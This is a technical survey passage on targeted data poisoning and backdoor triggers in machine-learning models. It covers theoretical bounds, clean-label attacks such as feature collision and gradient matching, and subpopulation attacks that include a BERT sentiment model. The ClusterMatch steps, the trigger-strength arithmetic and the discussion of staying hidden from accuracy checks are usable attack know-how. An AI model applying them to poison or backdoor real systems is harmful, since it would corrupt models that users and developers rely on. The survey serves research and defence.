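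Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, studied the *realizable* setting, where some classifier in the class makes no mistakes on clean data. They found that a learner can still push the adversarial risk to zero by collecting more data whenever the attacker's budget of $b$ examples grows more slowly than $n$, as $\sqrt n$ does.

One learner trains on $\sqrt{n/b}$ randomly chosen examples, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $b$ is the number the attacker can poison. With a million examples and $b=100$, it uses 100 examples, and the chance that any of them is poisoned is at most 1%. This works only if the attacker can't predict the random choice. Another learner splits the data into $\sqrt{bn}$ parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. In the same example, each of the 10,000 parts has 100 examples,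 and the poison can affect at most 1% of the classifiers, even if the attacker knows the partition.

If the budget is a fixed fraction of the data, however small, the attacker can make the learner misclassify almost any test point. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody show this with linear classifiers through the origin in three dimensions. Half of the population lies on a circle at height 1 with label $+1$, and the other half lies on a circle at height $-1$ with label $-1$. To attack a point on the upper circle, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the diametrically opposite arc of the lower circle. A tilted plane through the origin separates the altered data perfectly. The data now look like a clean sample from a different population that the learner is also supposed to handle, so the learner chooses the tilted plane and gets the target wrong.

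The two arcs make up $2\varepsilon/3$ of the population, so with $\varepsilon=0.1\%$ the poisoned model's average error is only about 0.07%. But the attacker can centre the arc on any point, so the adversarial risk is close to 100%.

This result applies to learners whose error on clean data goes to zero for every population that a linear classifier can separate. It need not hold for a learner whose error does not go to zero on some of those populations.

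### The optimal error when a perfect classifier exists

Hanneke and colleagues do this with a learner that also partitions the data and takes a vote, but each part contains only about $1/(7\varepsilon)$ examples, no matter how large $n$ is. In the example of the two circles, each part contains about 0.1 flipped examples on average, so most of the voting classifiers are trained on no flipped examples.

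The proof that this works in general is short:

- A suitable learner trained on $m$ clean examples has an expected error of at most $v/(m+1)$, so each voter has an error of at most $7v\varepsilon$.
- If the voters are wrong on $7v\varepsilon$ of the cases on average, at most $42v\varepsilon$ of test points can have a sixth or more of the voters against them.
- The poison reaches at most a sixth of the parts. At all other test points, then, fewer than a third of the voters are wrong even after the attack, and the majority is right.

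The adversarial risk is therefore at most $42v\varepsilon$. The same team proves that no learner can improve this bound by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses $v$ inputs that the class can label in every way. One input is very common, and each of the others has probability $\varepsilon/2$ and a random label. A rare input appears about $\varepsilon n/2$ times in the training set, so the attacker can usually relabel every occurrence of it. The training data then contain no information about its true label, so the learner can only guess. The rare inputs have a total probability of $(v-1)\varepsilon/2$, which leads to an adversarial risk of at least $v\varepsilon/32$ (the proof caps this bound at 1%).

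An untargeted attacker could overwhelm only a few of these rare inputs at once, causing total damage of order $\varepsilon$. The targeted attacker first sees which input will be tested, then uses the whole budget on it. This produces the factor $v$, which counts the small groups whose labels the learner has to find out separately.

### The poisoned coin

Perfect classifiers are rare in practice. In the *agnostic* setting, the learner only tries to do nearly as well as the best classifier in its class, and the theory is quite different.

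The simplest agnostic problem has a single input, whose label is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. The learner sees $n$ earlier labels and guesses the next one. The attacker, who already knows the next label, has altered up to $\varepsilon n$ of the earlier ones. A learner that knew $q$ would always guess the more likely label and be wrong with probability $\min(q,1-q)$.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner does badly at this. As $q$ goes from 0 to 1, the learner's probability of answering 1 rises continuously from 0 to 1. (A learner that answers 1 after seeing only zeros fails anyway.) At some value of $q$, that probability is exactly 1/2. A theorem of Michel Talagrand then implies that nearly every sample is within $\sqrt{n\ln(2n)}$ changes of one on which the learner answers 1, and also of one on which it answers 0. With a million tosses, the attacker can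 get the answer they want almost every time by changing about 3,800 of them, or 0.4% of the data. For a learner that takes a majority vote, this value of $q$ is 1/2. The best possible error there is 50%, and the attack raises it to nearly 100%.

Deterministic learners can still guarantee an error of at most a constant times the best classifier's error, plus a term of order $v\varepsilon$. But the constant has to be at least 2, so the guarantee isn't much use if the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time, because it then allows an error of at least 40%.

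*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomized learner can avoid most of this damage. In the coin example, the learner can draw about $1/\varepsilon$ tosses at random and predict the majority outcome. With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$ it draws 1,000 tosses, and on average the attacker has altered one of them. One altered toss can change the majority only when the vote is almost tied, which happens at most about 3% of the time. The small sample also adds one or two percentage points of uncertainty about $q$. Both effects are of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the excess error is also of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

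Their lower bound shows that any learner must pay about this much. Let $F(q)$ be the probability that the learner answers 1 after training on clean tosses of a coin with bias $q$. The attacker picks some $q$ near 1/2 and looks at the target toss. If it is a 1, they alter the data to look like tosses of a coin with bias $q-\varepsilon$. If it is a 0, they use $q+\varepsilon$. The learner's error is then

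$$q\,\big(1-F(q-\varepsilon)\big)+(1-q)\,F(q+\varepsilon),$$

which exceeds the best possible error by at least $\tfrac12\big[F(q+\varepsilon)-F(q-\varepsilon)\big]$.

A learner could keep this difference small by making $F$ nearly flat, so that its guess hardly depends on the data. But at $q=\tfrac12+\sqrt\varepsilon$ each wrong guess adds $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ to the expected error, so a learner that still guesses wrong with constant probability there loses order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ even without poison. The same is true at $\tfrac12-\sqrt\varepsilon$. To avoid this loss, $F$ has to rise from near 0 to near 1 over an interval of length $2\sqrt\varepsilon$. That interval contains $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ windows of width $2\varepsilon$, so $F$ rises by roughly $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in at least one of them. The attacker chooses the coin in the middle of that window.

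With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, the climb occurs between biases of about 46.8% and 53.2%. This range contains 32 windows, and the rise in one of them is about 3 points or more, which gives the attacker about 1.6 points of excess error.

### From one coin to many

Now take $v$ equally common inputs, each with its own coin. The attacker learns which input is the target, then uses the entire budget on that input's tosses. Those tosses make up $1/v$ of the data, so the attacker can alter a fraction $v\varepsilon$ of them, which equals the concentration $\varepsilon/p$ for a subpopulation with $p=1/v$. The result for one coin then suggests an excess error of order $\sqrt{v\varepsilon}$.

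This argument is incomplete because the attacker has to fix all the biases before the target is known, and the learner might be able to infer one coin's bias from the others. If all the coins had the same bias, for instance, the learner could pool their tosses, and the attacker's changes to one coin would have little effect.

Chornomaz and colleagues fill this gap by drawing each bias independently from a fixed distribution. Half of the time, the bias is at one of the two ends of the interval around 1/2, where a hesitant learner fails. The rest of the time, it is at a random point on a grid between them, where a learner that reacts sharply fails. The distribution doesn't depend on the learner, and the other coins carry no information about the target's. Only finitely many combinations of biases are possible, so any given learner fails on at least one fixed population at infinitely many sample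 sizes, and collecting more data doesn't remove the problem.

For the upper bound, the learner picks its classifier at random and prefers those with low training error. With $M$ classifiers to choose from, it picks $h$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{-t L_S(h)},\qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{\varepsilon}},$$

where $L_S(h)$ is the share of training examples that $h$ gets wrong. Poison changes each $L_S(h)$ by at most $\varepsilon$, so it changes the probability of picking any classifier by a factor of at most $e^{2t\varepsilon}$. The probability of predicting 1 at the target therefore moves by at most $4t\varepsilon=4\sqrt{\varepsilon\ln M}$. The random choice costs some accuracy, because the learner sometimes picks a classifier that isn't the best, but this cost is at most $(\ln M)/t=\sqrt{\varepsilon\ln M}$. A larger $t$ would lower that cost and make the learner easier to sway.

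A class with infinitely many classifiers needs an extra step. The learner first uses a random subsample, of order $\sqrt{v/\varepsilon}$ examples, to find a finite set of classifiers that represents the whole class well. When $v\varepsilon$ is small, the subsample is small enough that it probably contains no poison. The number of classifiers in this set is roughly exponential in $v$, so $\ln M$ becomes $v$ times a logarithm, and the excess error becomes $\sqrt{v\varepsilon}$ times a logarithm.

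The same selection rule is a standard tool in *differential privacy*, which requires that changing one person's record barely alters the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs. This protects privacy because an observer can't tell from the output whether the data included a particular record. It also limits poisoning, because an attacker who changes $\varepsilon n$ records can shift the logarithms of those probabilities by at most $\varepsilon n$ times the limit for one record.

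The learner doesn't have to keep its random choices secret. Chornomaz and colleagues have it draw one random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and predict 1 at input $x$ if the rule above would predict 1 there with probability at least $r$. An attacker who wants a 0 does best to push this probability as low as possible, whatever $r$ is, so seeing $r$ gives them no advantage. Once $r$ is known, the learner is in effect deterministic and fails on some population, but the attacker had to choose the population before the learner drew $r$.

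### What the rates amount to

The table gives the rates for $\varepsilon=0.1\%$ and $v=100$. The last column uses the constants from the proofs and assumes plenty of data.

| Setting | Order of the error | With a constant of 1 | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | $\varepsilon$ (excess) | 0.1% | At most 0.2% |
| Single-target, perfect classifier exists | $v\varepsilon$ | 10% | At least 0.3% |
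| Single-target, agnostic, randomized learner | $\sqrt{v\varepsilon}$ (excess) | 32% | At least 0.9% |
| Single-target, agnostic, deterministic learner | Constant (excess) | – | At least about 50% |

Constants aside, an attacker who knows the target can do a hundred times as much harm with the same 0.1% of poison if a perfect classifier exists, and about three hundred times as much if none does and the learner randomizes. These ratios are only rough, because the known upper and lower bounds are far apart. With $v=100$ and 0.1% poison, the upper bound for the realizable case, $42v\varepsilon$, is 420%, which gives no guarantee. It drops below 100% only when less than about 0.024% of the data is poison. The corresponding bound for randomized learners, $36\sqrt{v\varepsilon}\,\ln(e/(v\varepsilon))$, drops below 100% only when less than one example in 20 million is poisoned. Hanneke and colleagues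 did not try to optimize their constants, and they list closing the gap between the bounds as an open problem.

The attackers in these proofs rely on wrong labels. Mahloujifar and colleagues study a much weaker attacker, who controls each training example with probability $\varepsilon$ and can replace it only with a correctly labelled one. This attacker can still make any learner that sometimes misclassifies a chosen target do so more often. If a learner misclassifies the target in 10% of clean training runs and $\varepsilon=10\%$, the theorem guarantees that the attacker can raise that rate to about 11%.

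If the same attacker has no particular target and a perfect classifier exists, learning remains possible for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. The perfect classifier fits every correctly labeled example, and the clean examples eventually rule out inaccurate classifiers. But if the attacker can see the examples before choosing which to replace, learning can fail even when every label is correct, because the attacker can remove the examples that distinguish two candidate classifiers.

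### Subpopulations and local learners

The construction with many coins makes the inputs independent, so pooling data across them doesn't help the learner. Jagielski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for subpopulation attacks by restricting the learner instead. They use Vitaly Feldman's model from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), in which the population is a mixture of subpopulations, some common and many rare. A learner is *locally dependent* if its predictions on a subpopulation depend only on the training examples from that subpopulation. They prove that, with $n$ training examples and $k$ subpopulations, an attack with at most $n/k$ points succeeds against any such learner.

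If $n$ training examples are divided among $k$ subpopulations, the smallest subpopulation has at most $n/k$ examples, so $n/k$ poisoned points are enough to bring its poisoning ratio to 1. If both labels were equally plausible beforehand, a local learner will be wrong about that subpopulation at least half the time. With 100,000 examples and 1,000 subpopulations, this takes 100 points, or about 0.1% of the data.

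The theorem is about the smallest subpopulation. An attacker targeting one that makes up 5% of the data may need far more poison. The conclusion can also fail to hold if the learner has other information, such as a small set of trusted examples, knowledge of who contributed which data, or similar subpopulations whose labels usually agree with this one's. Most real models share parameters across subpopulations, so they are not strictly local.

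Relying on similar subpopulations can reduce accuracy, though. Feldman argued that when a population has many rare subpopulations, a learner has to fit the labels of isolated, unusual examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. A learner that overrules such labels because they disagree with the neighbours resists this attack, but will also be wrong about subpopulations that really are exceptions. The voting learner of Hanneke and colleagues has the same weakness. If a subpopulation's share of the data equals $\varepsilon$, the average voter trains on only a seventh of an example from it, so the vote on its members is largely a guess even without an attack.

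### Triggers

In the single-target game, the test point comes from the population, so the results above don't cover triggered inputs that never occur naturally. For these inputs, the memorization capacity of Manoj and Blum plays a role similar to $v$. It is at most $v$, because taking one input from each set it counts gives a collection that the class can label in every way. Unlike $v$, it also depends on the clean data, and it can be zero for a class with a large $v$.

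If the clean data vary in the direction of the trigger, the attacker also needs to know how strong to make it. Ordinary least squares gives a rough idea. Suppose that the features are independent Gaussians with mean 0, and that the clean data have variance $\nu^2$ along some direction $u$. The attacker adds poison equal in number to a fraction $c$ of the clean data. Each poison point is an ordinary input shifted by $\tau$ along $u$, with a label that is $s$ too high. With plenty of data, the fitted parameters move by $a$ along $u$, where $a$ minimizes

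$$\nu^2a^2+c\,\big[\nu^2a^2+(\tau a-s)^2\big].$$

Adding the trigger to an input then changes its prediction by

$$\tau a=\frac{c\tau^2}{(1+c)\,\nu^2+c\tau^2}\;s .$$

The trigger gets about half of the desired effect when $\tau=\nu/\sqrt c$. With 0.1% poison, this is a shift of 32 standard deviations along $u$. If there are 10,000 features of variance 1, the attacker can achieve this shift by changing every feature by about a third of a standard deviation. With a million features, 3% of a standard deviation each is enough. A typical clean prediction moves by only $0.016\,s$. A direction in which the clean data vary less needs a proportionally weaker trigger, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the best trigger direction is the one of least variance.

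### Worst cases and actual datasets

The lower bounds on single-target error come from populations built to be hard, with either rare inputs that have random labels or inputs whose labels are almost evenly split. A real dataset can be much safer. If a common input has the label 1 in 90% of cases, an attacker who wants to reverse a majority vote has to change 40% of that input's labels, and choosing the target carefully does not lower that number. A dataset's vulnerability depends on how many inputs have few relevant training examples or nearly balanced labels. $v$ does not measure this, because it describes the class of classifiers, not the data.

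The formulas are also uninformative for large models. A neural network's VC dimension is typically at least on the order of its parameter count. With a million parameters and 0.1% poison, $v\varepsilon$ is about 1,000, so the theorems are compatible both with an attacker who can change every prediction and with one who can change almost none.

The learners in the proofs aren't ready to use. With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, the voting scheme trains each classifier on about 140 examples, far too few for most modern models. The theorems assume an attacker who sees the whole training set, knows the learning algorithm and has unlimited computing power to search for the best poison. An attacker who can only upload a few documents and doesn't know what else the developer has collected may do much less damage than the bounds allow.

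## Experiments on single inputs and triggers

The theorems bound the harm a targeted attacker can do to an actual model only within a very wide range. Researchers have narrowed that range by attacking image classifiers. They pick a test image and a wrong class, alter a small part of the training data, train a model on the result and check what it predicts for that image.

Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels. The attacker can usually alter about 1% of the training images, or 500, under two restrictions that the theorems don't impose. The altered images must keep their correct labels, and each pixel value may change only slightly, commonly by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Someone who inspects a poisoned picture of a frog therefore sees a frog labeled "frog". Researchers call such attacks *clean-label*.

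### Relaxing a two-level problem

Let $x_0$ be the target image and $y'$ the wrong class that the attacker wants for it. The attacker looks for the poison $D_p$ that solves

$$\min_{D_p}\ \ell\big(\hat w(D_p);\,x_0,y'\big),\qquad \hat w(D_p)=\arg\min_w\sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup D_p}\ell(w;x,y),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The minimization on the right is the developer's ordinary training run, and it sits inside the attacker's own problem. The poison affects the target only through the trained parameters, so the attacker would have to train a new model to learn what each small change to the poison does. Goldblum and colleagues recount that early attacks solved the inner problem exactly. This is possible for support vector machines and other simple models but not for neural networks.

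Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, got around the inner problem by assuming that most of the network stays fixed. Developers often take a network that someone else has trained and retrain only its last layer on their own images. The fixed layers turn an image $x$ into a list of features $\phi(x)$, and the last layer is a linear classifier on those features. The attacker starts from an ordinary image $b$ of the wrong class and looks for an image $x$ that minimizes

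$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_0)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2 .$$

The first term moves the features of $x$ towards those of the target $x_0$, while the second keeps $x$ looking like $b$ to a person. A classifier that learns to put $x$ in the wrong class will then tend to put $x_0$ there too. This *feature collision* resembles the attack on linear regression that adds copies of $x_0$, but the poison copies only the target's features.

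Shafahi and colleagues attacked a classifier that told dogs from fish and was trained on 1,800 photographs. They targeted each of the 1,099 test images in turn, using a single poison image each time, and every attack succeeded. Overall accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or about two test images. The weights of the last layer rotated by 23 degrees on average, so a large change in the parameters had little effect on overall accuracy.

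The perfect score was largely due to the setting. Only the last layer was trained, and it had 2,048 weights and just 1,801 examples to fit, so it could always fit the poison image along with everything else. When Shafahi and colleagues trained the whole network, on CIFAR-10, one poison image no longer worked. Training changed the early layers so that the poison's features were back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. With 50 poison images, each containing a faint overlay of the target, they got a bird classified as a dog about 60% of the time.

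*Gradient matching*, which Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Witches' Brew*, works better on networks trained from scratch. Suppose that a training step moves the parameters from $w$ to $w-\eta g$. The loss for the wrong answer at the target then changes by about

$$-\eta\,\big\langle\nabla\ell(w;x_0,y'),\,g\big\rangle .$$

If $g$ points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled target, the step makes the wrong answer more likely. The attacker can't put the mislabelled target into the training set, so they alter correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in a similar direction.

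The attacker does this calculation on their own network and relies on the alignment carrying over to the developer's network, which it often does even though the two networks start from different random parameters. Geiping and colleagues drew ten cases at random from CIFAR-10 and trained eight new networks for each. With 1% of the training data poisoned, 90% of these networks gave the target the attacker's label. Feature collision succeeded about 1% of the time under the same conditions.

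Gradient matching also takes little computation. An earlier method approximated the inner problem by simulating a few training steps. Geiping and colleagues estimated that the earlier method would take over 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Gradient matching took less than four hours of processor time.

### Nine hundred attacks on pictures of planes

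Ten cases give a rough average but show little about how much targets differ. In *Not All Samples Are Equal*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore ran gradient matching on the first 100 images of planes in the CIFAR-10 test set. They tried to get each image classified as each of the nine other classes, 900 attacks in all, and ran eight trials of each attack with different random starting parameters. A trial counted as a success only if the network assigned the image to the chosen wrong class. The average success rate was 78.94%.

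| Successful trials out of eight | Number of attacks | Share of attacks | Expected share if every trial had a 78.94% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 528 | 58.67% | 15% |
| Four to seven | 215 | 23.89% | 84% |
| Three or fewer | 157 | 17.44% | 1% |

If all attacks were equally hard, most would succeed in some trials and fail in others. In fact, more than half never failed, and about one in six succeeded in less than 40% of trials. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the target and the wrong class, and not just on luck in training. (Eight trials are too few to call any one attack certain, since an attack with an 80% chance would win all eight about one time in six.)

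The 900 attacks may include a few in which a clean network already put the image in the class the attacker wanted, but this can't change the overall result much. If clean networks misclassify a tenth of the planes, only about ten attacks are affected, because a network puts each misclassified image in just one of the nine wrong classes.

An attacker usually cares about one image and gets one training run, so the average success rate of 79% is a poor guide to their chances. They can do much better than that if they are free to choose the target, but if they need a hard one, they may fail despite expecting to succeed.

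Some images have almost no chance of surviving an attack, though a developer might conclude from the average that any given image has about a one-in-five chance. A lower average success rate doesn't prove that a defence protects those images, either. If a defence stopped all 372 attacks that sometimes failed anyway, the average would drop from 79% to 59%, but the 528 attacks that always worked would be unaffected.

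Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluators report success on the images that are hardest to attack, so that easy targets don't make an attack look stronger than it is. They advise defenders to start with the most vulnerable images and propose measures to predict which ones those are.

A larger poisoning budget doesn't fully make up for a hard target. Xu and colleagues took ten images that clean networks classify correctly almost throughout training, and ten that clean networks often get wrong. On the reliable images, raising the budget from 1% to 5% raised the success rate only from 64% to 73%. On the unreliable ones, a budget of 0.1%, or 50 images, was enough for a 70% success rate. Some of those successes may have been easy, since a clean network sometimes already misclassifies the image, and may even give it the label the attacker wants.

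These results also give a rough value for adversarial risk as Hanneke and colleagues use the term, the chance that an attacker who knows the target can get it misclassified. Any wrong class counts as success for that attacker, so for these planes the risk at 1% poison is at least about 79%, even with clean labels and small changes to the pixels. In the experiments of Geiping and colleagues, the same type of network, a ResNet-18, had an ordinary test error of about 8% on CIFAR-10.

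The 79% comes from a separate poisoned dataset for each attack, and attacking many images with one dataset is much harder. With 4% poison, Geiping and colleagues succeeded 95% of the time against a single target. The success rate for each target was 65% with four targets at once and 18% with sixteen, or about three of the sixteen images.

### What happens to overall accuracy

Xu and colleagues point out that single-target attacks barely change overall performance, but they give no accuracy figures for their own poisoned models. Geiping and colleagues compared the accuracy of clean and poisoned networks on CIFAR-10 for seven versions of gradient matching, each with a budget of 1%. In the version closest to their main experiments, accuracy was 92.22% without poison and 92.08% with it.

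Across the seven versions, the poisoned networks were on average 0.11 percentage points less accurate, or 11 test images out of 10,000. Most of the differences are small enough to be noise from training, but six of the seven go in the same direction, so the poisoning probably reduces overall accuracy slightly. A developer who trains one network and measures an accuracy of 92.1% can't tell from that figure whether someone has poisoned the data.

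Misclassifying the target itself lowers test accuracy even less. The drop is 0.01 percentage points if the target is one of 10,000 test images, and zero if it isn't in the developer's test set.

### Triggers

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration of a trigger attack in *BadNets*. They trained a classifier for US traffic signs that classified stop signs as speed limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them. The classifier recognized such triggers reliably, and its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. The backdoor persisted after they retrained the network on Swedish signs, and the trigger lowered the new network's accuracy by 25% on average.

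The attacker in *BadNets* runs the entire training process and hands over a finished network, which is far more control than the contamination model allows. Later attacks often need only a few altered training images. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a clean-label trigger attack that requires no knowledge of the network's architecture. On CIFAR-10, altering 20 training images (0.04% of the total) caused networks to assign up to 95.72% of triggered images to the attacker's class. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, altering 520 images (0.4%) gave a success rate above 83% on triggered images without reducing accuracy on clean ones.

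The poison can be more concentrated than these percentages suggest, because all the altered images come from the class that the attacker wants the network to predict. ImageNet-100 has around 1,300 training images per class, so the 520 images make up about 40% of one class. In CIFAR-10, the 20 images make up only 0.4% of their class.

Trigger studies usually report two numbers. The survey *SoK* (2025) defines the *attack success rate* as the share of triggered inputs that activate the backdoor, and *clean accuracy* measures how the model performs on unaltered inputs. The success rate slightly overstates the damage due to poison, because a clean model also makes some of the same mistakes. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) trained a network on clean labels to measure how often this happens, and it misclassified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats but only 0.1% of triggered trucks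 as deer. The target damage is the success rate minus this base rate.

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how well a trigger works. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) compares several attacks on CIFAR-10. Blend and SIG both left networks with a clean accuracy of 93.7%, but Blend's trigger worked 94.1% of the time and SIG's 80.4%. BadNet left nearly the same clean accuracy, 93.2%, and its trigger worked 73.8% of the time.

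### From benchmark images to an attacker's own target

The attacks also work on images larger than those in CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues altered 0.05% of the training images by at most 8 steps per pixel and succeeded in 80% of cases. This success rate is less certain than the ones for CIFAR-10 because they trained only one network per case.

How much the attacker knows about the developer's network makes a bigger difference. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the attacker knows the clean training data, the architecture and the training procedure. Geiping and colleagues tested what happens when the developer uses a different architecture from the one the attacker prepared for. Poison made with a ResNet-18, again with a limit of 8 steps per pixel, succeeded 45% of the time against other ResNet-18 networks, but only 8% of the time against VGG11, a less similar architecture.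 Preparing the poison on several architectures at once raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that doesn't reveal its architecture, and used it to train five models. The attacker's label was among the top five predictions for the target in all five models, but was the top prediction in only one. The experiment tested a single target and allowed pixel values to change by up to 32 steps.

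A developer may also collect only part of what the attacker has put online. To simulate this, Geiping and colleagues removed a random 70% of the ImageNet training data, clean and poisoned alike, before training. The attack still worked in three of five runs.

Success also depends a good deal on which images the researchers choose as targets. Xu and colleagues repeated feature collision on CIFAR-10 with a fixed feature extractor, a setting similar to the one where Shafahi and colleagues never failed. The attack succeeded 28% of the time on images that clean networks had trouble classifying during training, and 1% of the time on those they classified most reliably. The image's class matters too. In a sample of easy and hard images from every class, gradient matching got planes misclassified as the wrong class that was hardest to produce 57% of the time, compared with 92% for cats.

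In the experiments, the attacker has the exact image file that the model will later see. Someone with a real motive may not be able to choose such a convenient image. Geiping and colleagues give the example of a person who wants a security system to classify their suitcase as safe. That person would have to predict the picture the scanner will take, or prepare an attack that works on many slightly different pictures of the suitcase.

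## Experiments on subpopulations

An attack that must work on many pictures of a suitcase is in effect a subpopulation attack. Jagielski and colleagues tested how much damage simple label flipping can do to whole groups of inputs.

Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who can't see the training data but has an *auxiliary dataset*, a separate sample from the same population, and knows the developer's model architecture and loss function. To simulate this, they divided each dataset into three non-overlapping parts: the developer's training set, the attacker's auxiliary dataset, and a test set for measuring the damage. On CIFAR-10, the developer and the attacker each have 25,000 images.

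### Choosing a group and poisoning it

If the data come with annotations such as age or race, the attacker can pick a combination of these, a method that Jagielski and colleagues call *FeatureMatch*. Their other method, *ClusterMatch*, needs no annotations:

1. Train a network like the developer's on the auxiliary dataset.
2. Run each auxiliary example through it and record the example's *representation*, the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes.
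3. Compress these lists to a few dimensions (ten in the CIFAR-10 experiments).
4. Sort the examples into 100 clusters of similar representations.
5. Pick a cluster to attack.

Poison aimed at some inputs is likely to affect others with similar representations in the network. On CIFAR-10, target damage in the five worst-hit clusters was 33 percentage points when clusters were based on a small network's last layer, compared with 19 points when they were based on raw pixels.

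The attacker makes the poison by taking examples of the chosen group from the auxiliary dataset and giving them all the same wrong label, the one that produces the highest loss. At $\rho=1$, the attacker adds one poisoned example for every clean example of the group in the training set.

### Damage to unseen members

The table gives results for ClusterMatch on four datasets. UTKFace contains face photographs, from which the model predicts gender. IMDB contains film reviews, which the model sorts into positive and negative. UCI Adult contains US census records, from which the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. VGG-16 is an image network and BERT is a language model, both already trained on other data. Damage is in percentage points, averaged over the five worst-hit clusters.

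| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without poison | Target damage, ρ = 1 | Target damage, ρ = 2 | Collateral damage, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 80.3% | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, all layers retrained | 86.3% | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace | VGG-16, last layer retrained | 84.6% | 13.2 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace | VGG-16, all layers retrained | 96.3% | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
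| IMDB | BERT, last layers retrained | 88.9% | 2.9 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| IMDB | BERT, all layers retrained | 91.3% | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |
| UCI Adult | Network with ten hidden units | 83.7% | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |

The worst single result was the CIFAR-10 attack with 126 poison points described earlier, on the fully retrained VGG-16. Target damage in the worst-hit cluster was 43 points at $\rho=0.5$ and 74 points at $\rho=1$, and doubling the poison again added almost nothing. Jagielski and colleagues give the 126 in their introduction, but in their results they list a size of 144, which is the number of clean examples in the worst-hit cluster averaged over the three poisoning ratios. The worst-hit cluster may differ between ratios, so the 126 could be the size of the cluster that was worst hit at $\rho=1$, where poison and clean examples are equal in number. It could also be a mistake, since the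 corresponding size for the small network is 126.8.

The UCI Adult results have a similar problem. At $\rho=2$, the attack caused damage of 67 points on one cluster. The paper reports 48 poison points, but this matches the size of the cluster, so the attack probably used about twice as many.

These results are for the most vulnerable clusters, which the researchers identified by measuring damage on the test set. Picking the worst of 100 noisy measurements exaggerates the damage somewhat. But on CIFAR-10, a cluster of this size has around 70 test images, enough to measure damage to within several points, so chance can't explain an average of 62 points. A real attacker can't use the developer's test set, but can find the weak clusters by trying the attack on the auxiliary dataset.

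### What overall accuracy reveals

The five worst-hit clusters for the fully retrained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 average 181 training images each, or 0.7% of the total. If a cluster makes up the same share of the test set, damage of 61.6 points adds only about 0.4 points to the overall error. Collateral damage adds another 1.3 points, so accuracy falls from 86.3% to about 84.6%.

This amounts to about 45 more misclassified images inside the cluster and 130 outside it, so the attack is less precise than it appears from the percentages. A developer who knows the model's clean accuracy might notice from the 1.7-point drop that something is wrong, but a slight loss of quality everywhere would produce the same drop.

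Attacks on film reviews are harder to spot than attacks on UTKFace. For the fully retrained BERT at $\rho=2$, damage to the worst-hit cluster was 51 points. That cluster makes up about 1% of the reviews, so this adds only 0.5 points to the overall error. Collateral damage was never more than 1 point. On UTKFace, the fully retrained network lost about 3 points of overall accuracy, nearly all of it outside the attacked clusters.

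The same arithmetic helps check claims that an attack is invisible. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) attacked a model that identifies vehicles by sound by relabelling 48 recordings of trucks as cars. The poisoned model labelled 95.7% of trucks as cars, yet overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks make up 2.7% of the recordings, so if the clean model had recognized nearly all of them, accuracy should have fallen by about 2.6 points. Perhaps the clean model already got many trucks wrong, or the poisoned model did better on other vehicles. Dahme says the clean model labelled about 0% of trucks as cars but doesn't give its accuracy on trucks, so it isn't clear how much damage the poison did.

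Reporting accuracy separately for each class would reveal an attack on all trucks, but it may not reveal an attack on a cluster, which usually covers only part of a class and has no name. Jagielski and colleagues looked at some of their UTKFace clusters and found that one consisted mostly of older white men, and another of bearded men and men with darker skin. A developer would have to think of such a group before checking the model's accuracy on it.

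### Less knowledge and better poison

Knowing the developer's architecture helps the attacker a great deal. When Jagielski and colleagues formed the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network, a ResNet-50, target damage to VGG-16 in the five worst-hit clusters fell from 61.6 points to 15.7 at $\rho=1$. The damage was also about 16 points at $\rho=0.5$ and $\rho=2$. They don't explain why quadrupling the poison made so little difference.

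An attacker who can alter images as well as labels can sometimes do more damage than by mislabelling alone. One method uses *influence functions*, which estimate how a small change to a training example would affect the loss on other inputs. On ten UTKFace groups, with only the last layer of VGG-16 retrained, this raised average target damage from 8 to 39 points at $\rho=1$, but took over five hours per attack. A faster approximation reached 16 points in 40 seconds. When the developer retrained all layers, influence functions were too slow to run, and the approximation did worse than plain mislabelling (18 points against 24).

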